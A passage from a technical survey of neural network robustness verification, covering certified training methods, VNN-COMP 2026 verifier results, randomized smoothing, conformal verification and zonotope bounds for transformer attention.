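The number of unstable neurons predicts difficulty better than the size of the network does, because stable neurons never need splitting. With 20 unstable neurons, the verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs. With 100, the maximum rises to about 10^30, so the verifier can finish in practice only if its bounds settle most cases early.

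## Training networks so that their output sets stay small

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images found by an attack, makes the network harder to fool but hardly any easier to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five image classifiers this way, and their accuracy under a strong attack ranged from 33% to 99%. Given 1,000 seconds per image, a complete verifier certified none of the first ten test images for any classifier. When the training loss included an enclosure, networks of the same design reached certified accuracies of 28% to 99% on the same tasks. Most certificates for larger networks come from this second method, known as certified training.

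### One training step

Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. If m_j is the correct class's margin over rival class j, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(-m_j)).

To make a network robust, we want to lower the largest loss that any perturbation in P can cause, but computing this loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses a lower bound on it, the loss at the worst perturbation that an attack finds. Certified training uses an upper bound, which it computes by passing {x} ⊕ P through the network, finding a lower bound on every margin, and substituting these bounds for the m_j in the loss formula.

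The bounds l and u, the slopes λ and the errors μ are functions of the network's weights, so backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the final bound. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

To see one step in numbers, give x₂ an adjustable weight w in the two-neuron example:

z₁ = x₁ + w·x₂, z₂ = x₁ - w·x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

So far w has been 1. Suppose y is the rival class's score and the correct class always scores 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2 for any w between 0 and 1, so the network is robust. But the upper bound on y is 2 + 2w with intervals and 2 + w with DeepZ. At w = 1 both bounds exceed 2.5, so neither proves robustness.

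With intervals, the margin's lower bound at w = 1 is -1.5, so the loss is log(1 + e^1.5), or about 1.70, and its gradient with respect to w is 1.64. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.5 reduces w to 0.18. The interval bound on y falls to 2.36, and the network passes. Training with DeepZ takes two steps, which reduce w to 0.42 and the bound to 2.42.

The network was just as robust before this training, since the maximum of y was already 2. Training only made the robustness provable, by making the output depend very little on x₂. If x₂ helps to tell the classes apart, accuracy will fall. The proof requires w below 0.25 with intervals but only below 0.5 with DeepZ, so training with a tighter enclosure should reduce accuracy less.

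### DiffAI, interval training and set-based training

DiffAI, from 2018, propagates a zonotope plus a box and computes the loss at the worst point within the resulting output bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues developed at about the same time, does the same with intervals alone.

IBP training is unstable if it starts with the full perturbation set, so Gowal and colleagues increased ε gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). Later researchers shortened this schedule with better initial network weights and an extra penalty term.

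Both methods reduce the output set to a single worst point before computing the gradient. Koller and colleagues keep the whole zonotope. For an output zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G, their set-based loss is

(1 - τ)·L(c) + (τ/ε)·‖G‖/n,

where L(c) is the cross-entropy loss at the centre, n is the number of classes, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G. The norm stands in for the zonotope's volume, which would take too much computation. The parameter τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and a small output set.

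The gradient of ‖G‖ with respect to G is G/‖G‖, so the size term shortens each output generator in proportion to its length. In the original two-neuron example, y → 1 + β₁ + ½β₃ + ½β₄ has generators 1, ½ and ½. Their norm is 1.22 and the gradient is (0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A loss on the upper bound of y would have the same gradient for all three generators, because that bound adds their lengths.

The gradients for the centre and the generators together form another zonotope, which Koller and colleagues call a gradient set. It assigns every output point its own gradient, and the size term pulls each point towards the centre. Backpropagation through an affine layer multiplies the gradient set by Wᵀ. A ReLU adds extra terms, because λ and μ also depend on the generators through l and u. The gradient for an affine layer's weight matrix is c'hᵀ + G'Hᵀ, where c' and G' are the centre and generators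 of the gradient set at the layer's output, and h and H are those of the zonotope entering the layer.

One drawback is that the size term penalizes spread in every direction, even spread that can't change the predicted class, such as a generator that raises all the class scores equally.

Koller and colleagues compared the method with IBP, TRADES and SABR on six-layer convolutional networks. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. SABR runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point it finds. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes). Each table cell gives standard accuracy (on unperturbed images), followed by certified accuracy from a single zonotope pass without splitting. The figures are averages over the best three of five runs.

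| Dataset, ε | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4%, 0% | 97.8%, 95.6% | 97.9%, 92.8% | 98.8%, 95.9% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 91.3%, 0% | 72.3%, 46.9% | 81.8%, 12.6% | 82.7%, 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0%, 0% | 46.5%, 36.8% | 54.2%, 40.0% | 63.9%, 37.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1%, 0% | 9.6%, 2.9% | 13.7%, 3.7% | 16.7%, 0.02% |

Set-based training had the highest standard accuracy of the three certified methods on every dataset. It had the highest certified accuracy only on MNIST, where its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, its networks classified 14.8% of the images correctly under attack, but the zonotope pass could certify almost none of them.

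The single-pass test puts SABR at a disadvantage, as its inventors verify its networks with branch and bound. SABR reaches 63.6% on CIFAR-10 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, which uses larger networks and complete verification.

Extra depth didn't help set-based training under this test either. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network with the same τ of 0.005 had a certified accuracy of 38.5%, slightly higher than the six-layer network's. Raising τ to 0.1 lifted certified accuracy to 41.6% but cut standard accuracy from 60.0% to 54.9%.

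An epoch on MNIST took 61 seconds with set-based training, 20 with IBP and 6 with ordinary training. Koller and colleagues limit the number of generators by carrying the ReLU errors as intervals and adding them only at the end. They also replace the input box with a smaller zonotope whose generators point towards a few adversarial examples. This zonotope leaves out some allowed perturbations, so the training loss is no longer a sound bound. This doesn't affect the certificate, which comes from a separate check after training.

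### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained each network with one of several enclosures and certified it with the same one. The table gives the certified accuracy of convolutional networks. Tightness is the area under the curve from their earlier test on an ordinarily trained network, and a higher value means a tighter enclosure. hBox, a simple case of DiffAI's sets, uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact expressions for stable ones. CROWN-IBP here means CROWN with interval bounds for the hidden neurons.

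| Enclosure in training | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Intervals gave the best results in both columns, even though they were by far the loosest enclosures. Tighter enclosures also did worse than intervals in almost all the other tests. The exception was a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP beat intervals by 41.1% to 40.4%.

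The optimization must be why training with hBox gives worse results than training with intervals. hBox bounds are always at least as tight as interval bounds, so hBox can certify any network that intervals can. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox. Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient descent doesn't.

One problem is that the loss can jump as the weights change. For example, ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [-1, 1] is never below 1. Writing z = x + w, CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(z) switches from 0 to z at w = 0, so the lower bound on the output is 1 for w just below zero and almost 0 for w just above. The gradient on one side doesn't reflect this drop, so an optimizer can step across it and end up at a worse point. CROWN-IBP and hBox have similar jumps.

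DeepZ has no such discontinuities, because its parallelogram shrinks smoothly to a line as a neuron becomes stable. DeepZ's problem is what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The slope u/(u - l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and the next layer's slopes are ratios of bounds that already contain it. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ, interval bounds change piecewise linearly in δ, while DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

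The best evidence for the effect of jumps comes from a test in which Jovanović and colleagues loosened the intervals before each ReLU. Loosening them by 1 on each side gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST, while a version with very frequent jumps gave only 57.0% despite its tighter bounds. Tightness still matters, since loosening the intervals by 5 reduced certified accuracy to 13.4%. The evidence for the effect of sensitivity is less direct. The researchers also redesigned existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but this often made another property worse, and none of the new versions beat intervals.

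Tightness on an ordinary network may also be the wrong measure, because training changes the network to suit the enclosure. Melis and colleagues cite research showing that interval training brings interval bounds closer to the true ranges, while training with other relaxations doesn't have this effect. In the two-neuron example, too, the interval bound 2 + 2w approaches the true maximum of 2 as w shrinks.

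Later results make the paradox look less general. Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST with their own set-based loss, and certified accuracy was 97.1% using zonotopes and 96.0% using intervals. So zonotopes can train better than intervals under a different loss, at least at ε = 0.1, which is much easier than the 0.3 in the table above. The final check also used zonotopes, which may have favoured the network trained with them.

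Jovanović and colleagues note that mixing enclosures, by starting training with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually changing to intervals, also often beats using intervals alone. Kaulen and colleagues found that poor tuning had lowered the published results for this method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their automated search over training settings raised the method's standard accuracy nearly 6 percentage points above the best result in the literature.

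### Mixing attacks with intervals

A pure interval loss often suppresses more of the network than robustness requires, so the most successful recent methods combine it with adversarial training. The simplest is MTL-IBP, whose loss is

α·L_IBP + (1 - α)·L_adv.

L_IBP is the interval loss, and L_adv is the loss at the perturbed image that an attack finds. The true worst-case loss lies between the two. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls a loss expressive if it can move continuously from one to the other as α goes from 0 to 1, and reports that this flexibility is crucial for good results.

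In the two-neuron example with w = 1, the strongest attack reaches y = 2, for a loss of 0.47, while the interval loss is 1.70. The attack loss doesn't change with w, so only the interval loss pushes w down, with a strength scaled by α. If x₂ is useful for classification, w can settle at a higher value than under pure interval training. Interval bounds may then fail to certify the network, so researchers usually check such networks with a stronger verifier, branch and bound.

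Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods across a range of settings instead of using one network per method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR gave the best results when standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods they tested, including plain IBP, was best in some part of the range.

Other recent methods train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student learns to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, while an interval loss keeps the student verifiable. De Palma's CC-Dist instead trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT (81.55% against 79.21%) but slightly lower certified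 accuracy (64.60% against 65.08%).

### The price in accuracy

The 2026 verification competition included six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give each network's accuracy on 10,000 test images, certified with α,β-CROWN. CNN-7 is a seven-layer network that researchers commonly use to compare certified training methods.

| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
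|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Wider layers raised standard accuracy slightly in all three settings but raised certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy may be lower partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images.

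The 66.04% at 2/255 and the 28.35% on TinyImageNet are slightly above AD-CERT's 65.08% and 28.19%. At 8/255, AD-CERT has the best result for a ReLU network, 35.84%. Plain IBP reaches 35.28% in the same comparison, so years of new methods have raised certified accuracy by about half a percentage point, though standard accuracy rose from 48.5% to 53.7%. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy. Its architecture limits how much a change in the input can change the output.

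Some published figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used a fifth of the training images for this purpose instead, every method they tested did worse on CIFAR-10. (Setting those images aside may also have left fewer for training.)

The loss of accuracy is clearest when the same architecture is trained both adversarially and for certification. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher had 73.55% standard accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under attack. For the certified student, these figures fell to 53.69% and 36.69%. The verifier certified 35.84% of the images for the student, so only 0.85% withstood the attack but were not certified. A perfect verifier could add at most that 0.85% for this network, so any larger improvement would have to come from training.

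### Choosing the network to suit the verifier

Certified training is a fair answer to the usual objection that set-based verification doesn't scale to useful networks, as long as one is free to choose the weights. Engineers often design a product so that they can test it, and a slightly less accurate but provably robust network may be the better one to deploy. The results at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 make this plausible. The CNN-7 for 8/255 is much harder to justify, because it misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images.

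Certified training doesn't help someone who needs a certificate for an existing network, because a proof about the retrained network doesn't apply to the original. This matters most for large models that are expensive to train, although researchers have retrained individual components of language models to make them easier to verify. Certified training also requires choosing the perturbation set in advance. A network trained to withstand small independent changes to each pixel may still be impossible to certify against rotations.

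The networks in these experiments are also small by current standards, yet certifying them can take a long time. For the best MTL-IBP settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy unchanged. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of giving verifiers more and more time.

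Training for verifiability works best when any network that passes the check is acceptable. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* gives an example from control. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that is positive on all unsafe states and zero or negative on all starting states. Wherever it equals zero, it must also decrease as the system moves. If such a function exists, no trajectory can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. The method represents this function as a neural network and bounds its values over whole sets of states during training. The loss is the sum of the amounts by which these bounds violate the three conditions. A loss of zero therefore proves safety without a separate verification step.

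This function has no accuracy to lose, because it serves no other purpose. An image classifier, however, must also classify unseen images correctly, and even a perfect certified loss in training covers only the neighbourhoods of the training images.

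## What set-based verifiers have certified on benchmarks

Results from different research groups are hard to compare because the networks, perturbation sizes, computers and time limits differ. The annual competition VNN-COMP removes most of these differences by running every verifier on the same queries with the same time limits. It began in 2020, so earlier results come from the developers' own papers.

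### From AI2 to a million neurons

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 in 2018 on 20 networks that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. AI2 could handle both fully connected and convolutional networks. Exact verifiers of the time often took hours on simple fully connected ones.

DeepZ raised the limit on network size later that year. In the RefineZono comparison, it certified 97% of the images for a DiffAI-trained digit classifier with 88,500 neurons, but only 7% for a much smaller classifier trained without DiffAI.

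GPUs then made single passes fast. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), Müller, Serre and colleagues describe GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that exploits the sparsity of the computation. It proved the robustness of a 34-layer residual network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Like CROWN, it works backward through the network and stores no generator matrix.

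### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP 2026, whose main track had 24 benchmarks. Each query consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the image classifier VGG-16. The developers chose between rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Most chose one with 32 virtual processors and a 24-gigabyte GPU, while nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and no GPU.

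A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum total of 2,400. The table gives the totals that Ladner and colleagues report for the set-based tools and the winner. The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Main representation | Score | Proved | Refuted | Counted as wrong |
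|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Mixed, including zonotopes and star sets | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Linear bound propagation with branch and bound won, as it had in 2025. PyRAT, the best verifier built mainly on zonotopes, produced 80% as many proofs as the winner. Vibecheck came very close to winning, but it combines so many techniques that we can't infer much from its total about zonotopes or star sets on their own. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and none of its answers counted as wrong.

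The totals also depend on which benchmarks a tool could handle. PyRAT has results on all 24, NNV on 19 and CORA on 13. Averaged over the benchmarks each tool has results on, CORA scored 81.2 points, PyRAT 75.6 and NNV 60.5. These averages favor CORA, because its 13 benchmarks leave out most of the large image classifiers. CORA entered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks but solved no queries there.

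nnenum solved 78% of the sentence-classifier queries, but penalties for 54 wrong answers cut its score on that benchmark to 2.9 out of 100.

The previous year's scores are in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. All 16 benchmarks in that year's main track returned in 2026 in some form. On these, PyRAT's share of the possible points rose from 77% to 89% and CORA's from 62% to 66%. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its gain. Both tools did much worse on the eight benchmarks that joined the main track in 2026, where PyRAT got 48% of the points and CORA got none.

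### Proofs and counterexamples

A tool can score points on a benchmark by refuting queries, without proving any. On CIFAR-100, the new tool n2v refuted 32 queries and proved none. A good attack is enough to find a counterexample, so the number of proofs is a better measure of what set propagation can do.

The next table counts only proofs. The third column gives the number of inputs that can vary. A dash means the tool did not enter. Ladner and colleagues omit tools that timed out on every query of a benchmark, and the table shows them as zeros.

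| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 125 | 88 | 93 | 0 |
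| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 139 | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 | – |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 0 | – |

NNV's counts may include positive answers that are not proofs, because the competition results don't separate its star-set answers from those of its statistical method, which doesn't prove robustness.

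Verification has become much faster on the small ACAS Xu networks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, PyRAT settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. On the first 45 queries, all of them provable, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per query, CORA took 2 to 8, and nnenum took 1 to 78.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers to sort small colour photographs into 100 and 200 classes, respectively. PyRAT proved 69% as many queries as α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and 54% as many on TinyImageNet. The 100-second time limit probably reduced the number PyRAT proved, since several of its TinyImageNet proofs took more than 90 seconds.

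These proof rates are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied both benchmarks, made the task harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could already certify. The team also kept some images with known adversarial examples to check the verifiers' soundness.

### What makes a query provable

Parameter count is a bad predictor of whether verification will succeed. The largest two-level lattice networks have 67 million parameters, and PyRAT settled every query on them. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many, and PyRAT proved only 35% of the queries on them. Input splitting works well on a lattice network, which has only two inputs, but not on an image with 3,072 varying values.

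Set-based verifiers can still handle many varying inputs if each varies only a little. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier recognizes an object when a robot's camera moves slightly. All 5,376 input values may change at once, and the networks are similar in size to those for CIFAR-100. But the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, so each value's range should be narrow and few neurons should be unstable. PyRAT proved 93 of the 100 queries and CORA proved 90.

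The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which should make them far easier to certify than ordinary residual networks of that size. The competition has no ordinarily trained versions to compare them with, but the gap between DeepZ's 97% and 7% suggests that the difference would be large.

ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. Its 2026 benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 96 of the 120 queries and refuted the rest. PyRAT proved 70 and NNV 51.

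Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT puzzles as networks, in much the same way as the NP-hardness proof. Half of its 100 puzzles have no solution, which makes their corresponding properties provable. α,β-CROWN and CORA proved all 50, PyRAT proved 39, nnenum proved 3 and NNV proved none. The puzzles are random and have at most 100 variables, and modern solvers handle most puzzles of that kind easily, so these results don't contradict the hardness theorem.

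### VGG-16

PyRAT proved 15 of 18 queries on a network with 138 million parameters, but how impressive that is depends on which queries it proved. They range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. With a dense generator matrix, the first layer needs thousands of times as much memory when all the values vary as when only ten pixels do.

PyRAT took between 35 and 59 seconds for each of its 15 proofs, and α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds for the same queries. The other three took α,β-CROWN about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved one of them, also in about 18 minutes, and PyRAT proved none. These three presumably perturb far more of the image than the others, but Ladner and colleagues don't list the number of varying pixels for each query.

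The 2025 results were similar. α,β-CROWN proved 17 queries and refuted one, while nnenum proved 14 with star sets and PyRAT proved 13. So set-based verifiers can certify a full-size ImageNet classifier against some small perturbation sets. Measuring certified accuracy on ImageNet would require far more than 18 queries and the same perturbation set for every image.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention, which multiplies uncertain quantities and applies softmax. The two in the competition are tiny, with two and three layers, and classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. Their developers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is affine after training. Every pixel value may change by up to 1/255.

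PyRAT proved 70 of the 200 queries. The α,β-CROWN team had again removed the images that a simple bound could certify and those for which an attack succeeded. PyRAT had proved 83 of 200 in 2025, and α,β-CROWN's count went from 125 to 123, so neither tool made visible progress on these networks in a year.

According to the official results, a verifier called ACT proved all 200 queries in the vision-transformer benchmark, in at most 1.5 seconds each. This is hard to believe, because α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of these queries and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were counted as wrong. The vision-transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT's answers are correct, because it leaves out nearly all images with adversarial examples, so a tool that answered "robust" every time would probably lose no points.

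ACT's answers also lowered the other tools' scores, because the organizers rescale scores by the best result. Without ACT, PyRAT would have scored 57 on this benchmark instead of 35.

### Queries that run out of time

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but many queries still take too long. Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark on this problem, ran α,β-CROWN on the six MTL-IBP networks from the previous section, with 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. These timeouts alone took 832 hours of computing.

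On CIFAR-10, the timeout rate was about 1.3% for the networks trained at 8/255, but 6.6% and 14.3% for the two trained at 2/255. The rate was probably lower at 8/255 because training against a larger perturbation suppresses more of the network, which leaves fewer unstable neurons to split.

The timeouts also make it unclear which of the two networks trained at 2/255 is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every query that timed out were provable, it would reach 72.6% and the wide network 74.6%.

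The competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of them chosen from the timeouts. The time limit averaged six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11. PyRAT proved 6 and refuted 10, and NNV and CORA proved none.

### Sound methods and unsound answers

A mathematically sound verification method can still give wrong results if its implementation has bugs or rounding errors. SoundnessBench tests for such errors using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025, CORA reported proofs for 18 of the benchmark's 50 queries, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, including those 18.

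Whether CORA was wrong depends on the numerical tolerance allowed for counterexamples. The organizers found that replaying a counterexample on different hardware can change the network's output slightly, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores. CORA lost no points when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, but all 18 proofs counted as wrong when the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

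In the 2026 version, CORA reported 14 proofs, and none counted as wrong. The organizers would eventually like to require every verifier to output a proof with its answer. An independent program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.

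Suppose f returns class y with probability p > ½ on these noisy copies. If an adversary moves x by δ, that probability may fall. For a given δ, the worst possible f returns y exactly on a half-space facing away from δ, and the probability then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. This stays above ½ as long as

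‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

So g returns y everywhere within that radius, which is 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. The proof doesn't use the internal structure of f, so it doesn't involve unstable neurons or generators.

The method estimates p by sampling because its value is unknown. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of overestimating p. Even if all the copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

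Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image. No set-based verifier has reached a comparable certified accuracy on ImageNet.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results above. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets one pixel value change by 0.5, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. The ℓ2 radius would have to be 1.52 to cover a change of 1/255 in every value.

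A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so a system that uses the original network f directly gets no guarantee from it. Computing g's answer exactly would take infinitely many samples, so in practice a system estimates it from many runs of f, and the estimate may occasionally differ from g's answer. With a 0.1% error rate per image, we can expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 images. That is acceptable for many applications, but a sound set-based proof has no such error rate.

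### Conformal methods

Conformal verification gives a weaker guarantee. It draws random perturbations from P, runs the network on each, and scores how bad each output is, for example by the largest margin by which a wrong class wins. Suppose we draw 999 perturbations and record the worst score. If we draw one more from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one exceeds the recorded score with probability at most 1/1,000, whatever the size of the network.

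The guarantee covers random perturbations, not ones chosen by an adversary, and in high dimensions these are very different. For example, a linear classifier might have 3,072 inputs, each between -1 and 1, and fail when their sum exceeds 1,536. If the inputs are independent and uniformly random, the sum has a standard deviation of 32, so the failure threshold is 48 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of exceeding it is below 10^-166, so no feasible amount of random sampling will find a failure. But an adversary can cause one by setting every input to 0.6. A zonotope verifier would compute the sum's exact maximum, 3,072, and immediately find a counterexample.

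In 2025, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries held, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100 and found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of their answers conflict. With the tolerance of one millionth, exactly 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. NNV's conformal method may explain these errors. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks and inputs but can provide only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues don't state which of NNV's methods produced the wrong answers, but such errors are to be expected when a guarantee rests on random sampling instead of a proof.

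The guarantee needed depends on the threat. A conformal bound may be enough if the disturbance is sensor noise with a known distribution. It would be a poor fit for avionics, where *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* notes that the certification standard DO-178C accepts formal methods but emphasizes sound ones.

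## Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which use two operations that ReLU networks lack. They multiply uncertain quantities by each other, and they pass some of the results through softmax, which exponentiates and divides. Zonotopes can't represent the result of either exactly.

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called its embedding and updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that processes each token separately. A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to its input, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream.

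An attention sublayer contains several heads. Each head multiplies token i's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then computes

- the scores a_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of a query vector,
- the weights s_ij = exp(a_ij)/Σ_r exp(a_ir), which is the softmax of token i's scores,
- the outputs o_i = Σ_j s_ij v_j.

The queries, keys and values are affine in the input, so a zonotope represents them exactly. But the attention scores are products of queries and keys, the outputs are products of attention weights and values, and all of these quantities depend on the same perturbed input.

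### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Take two affine expressions with the same noise symbols, x = x₀ + Σ a_iβ_i and y = y₀ + Σ b_iβ_i. Their product is

xy = x₀y₀ + Σ (x₀b_i + y₀a_i)β_i + (Σ a_iβ_i)(Σ b_iβ_i).

Every term except the last is affine and stays as it is. The verifier bounds the last term by an interval and gives it a new noise symbol, as it does for the approximation error of a ReLU. The quickest bound to compute on the last term's absolute value is (Σ|a_i|)(Σ|b_i|).

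For example, let x = 3 + β₁ + β₂ and y = 2 + β₁ - β₂. Then

xy = 6 + 5β₁ - β₂ + (β₁ + β₂)(β₁ - β₂).

Each bracket ranges over [-2, 2], so the quick bound on the last term is ±4, and the product appears to range over [-4, 16]. Multiplying out the brackets gives β₁² - β₂². Squares of noise symbols lie between 0 and 1, so this term can't leave [-1, 1]. The enclosure becomes

xy → 6 + 5β₁ - β₂ + β₃,

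with range [-1, 13]. The true range is [0, 12.25], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 20].

The tighter bound takes more computation because the verifier has to process every pair of noise symbols. In the first block, a score depends on only two tokens, but once attention has mixed the tokens, a score can depend on all of them. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. If all of them can vary in a 20-token sentence, the input alone contributes 15,360 noise symbols, which form 118 million pairs. Each head computes 210 scores for that sentence, since a token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

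Small perturbations are much easier. Halving every generator halves the affine part of the product but quarters the error. (The error of an unstable ReLU only halves when its bounds do.)

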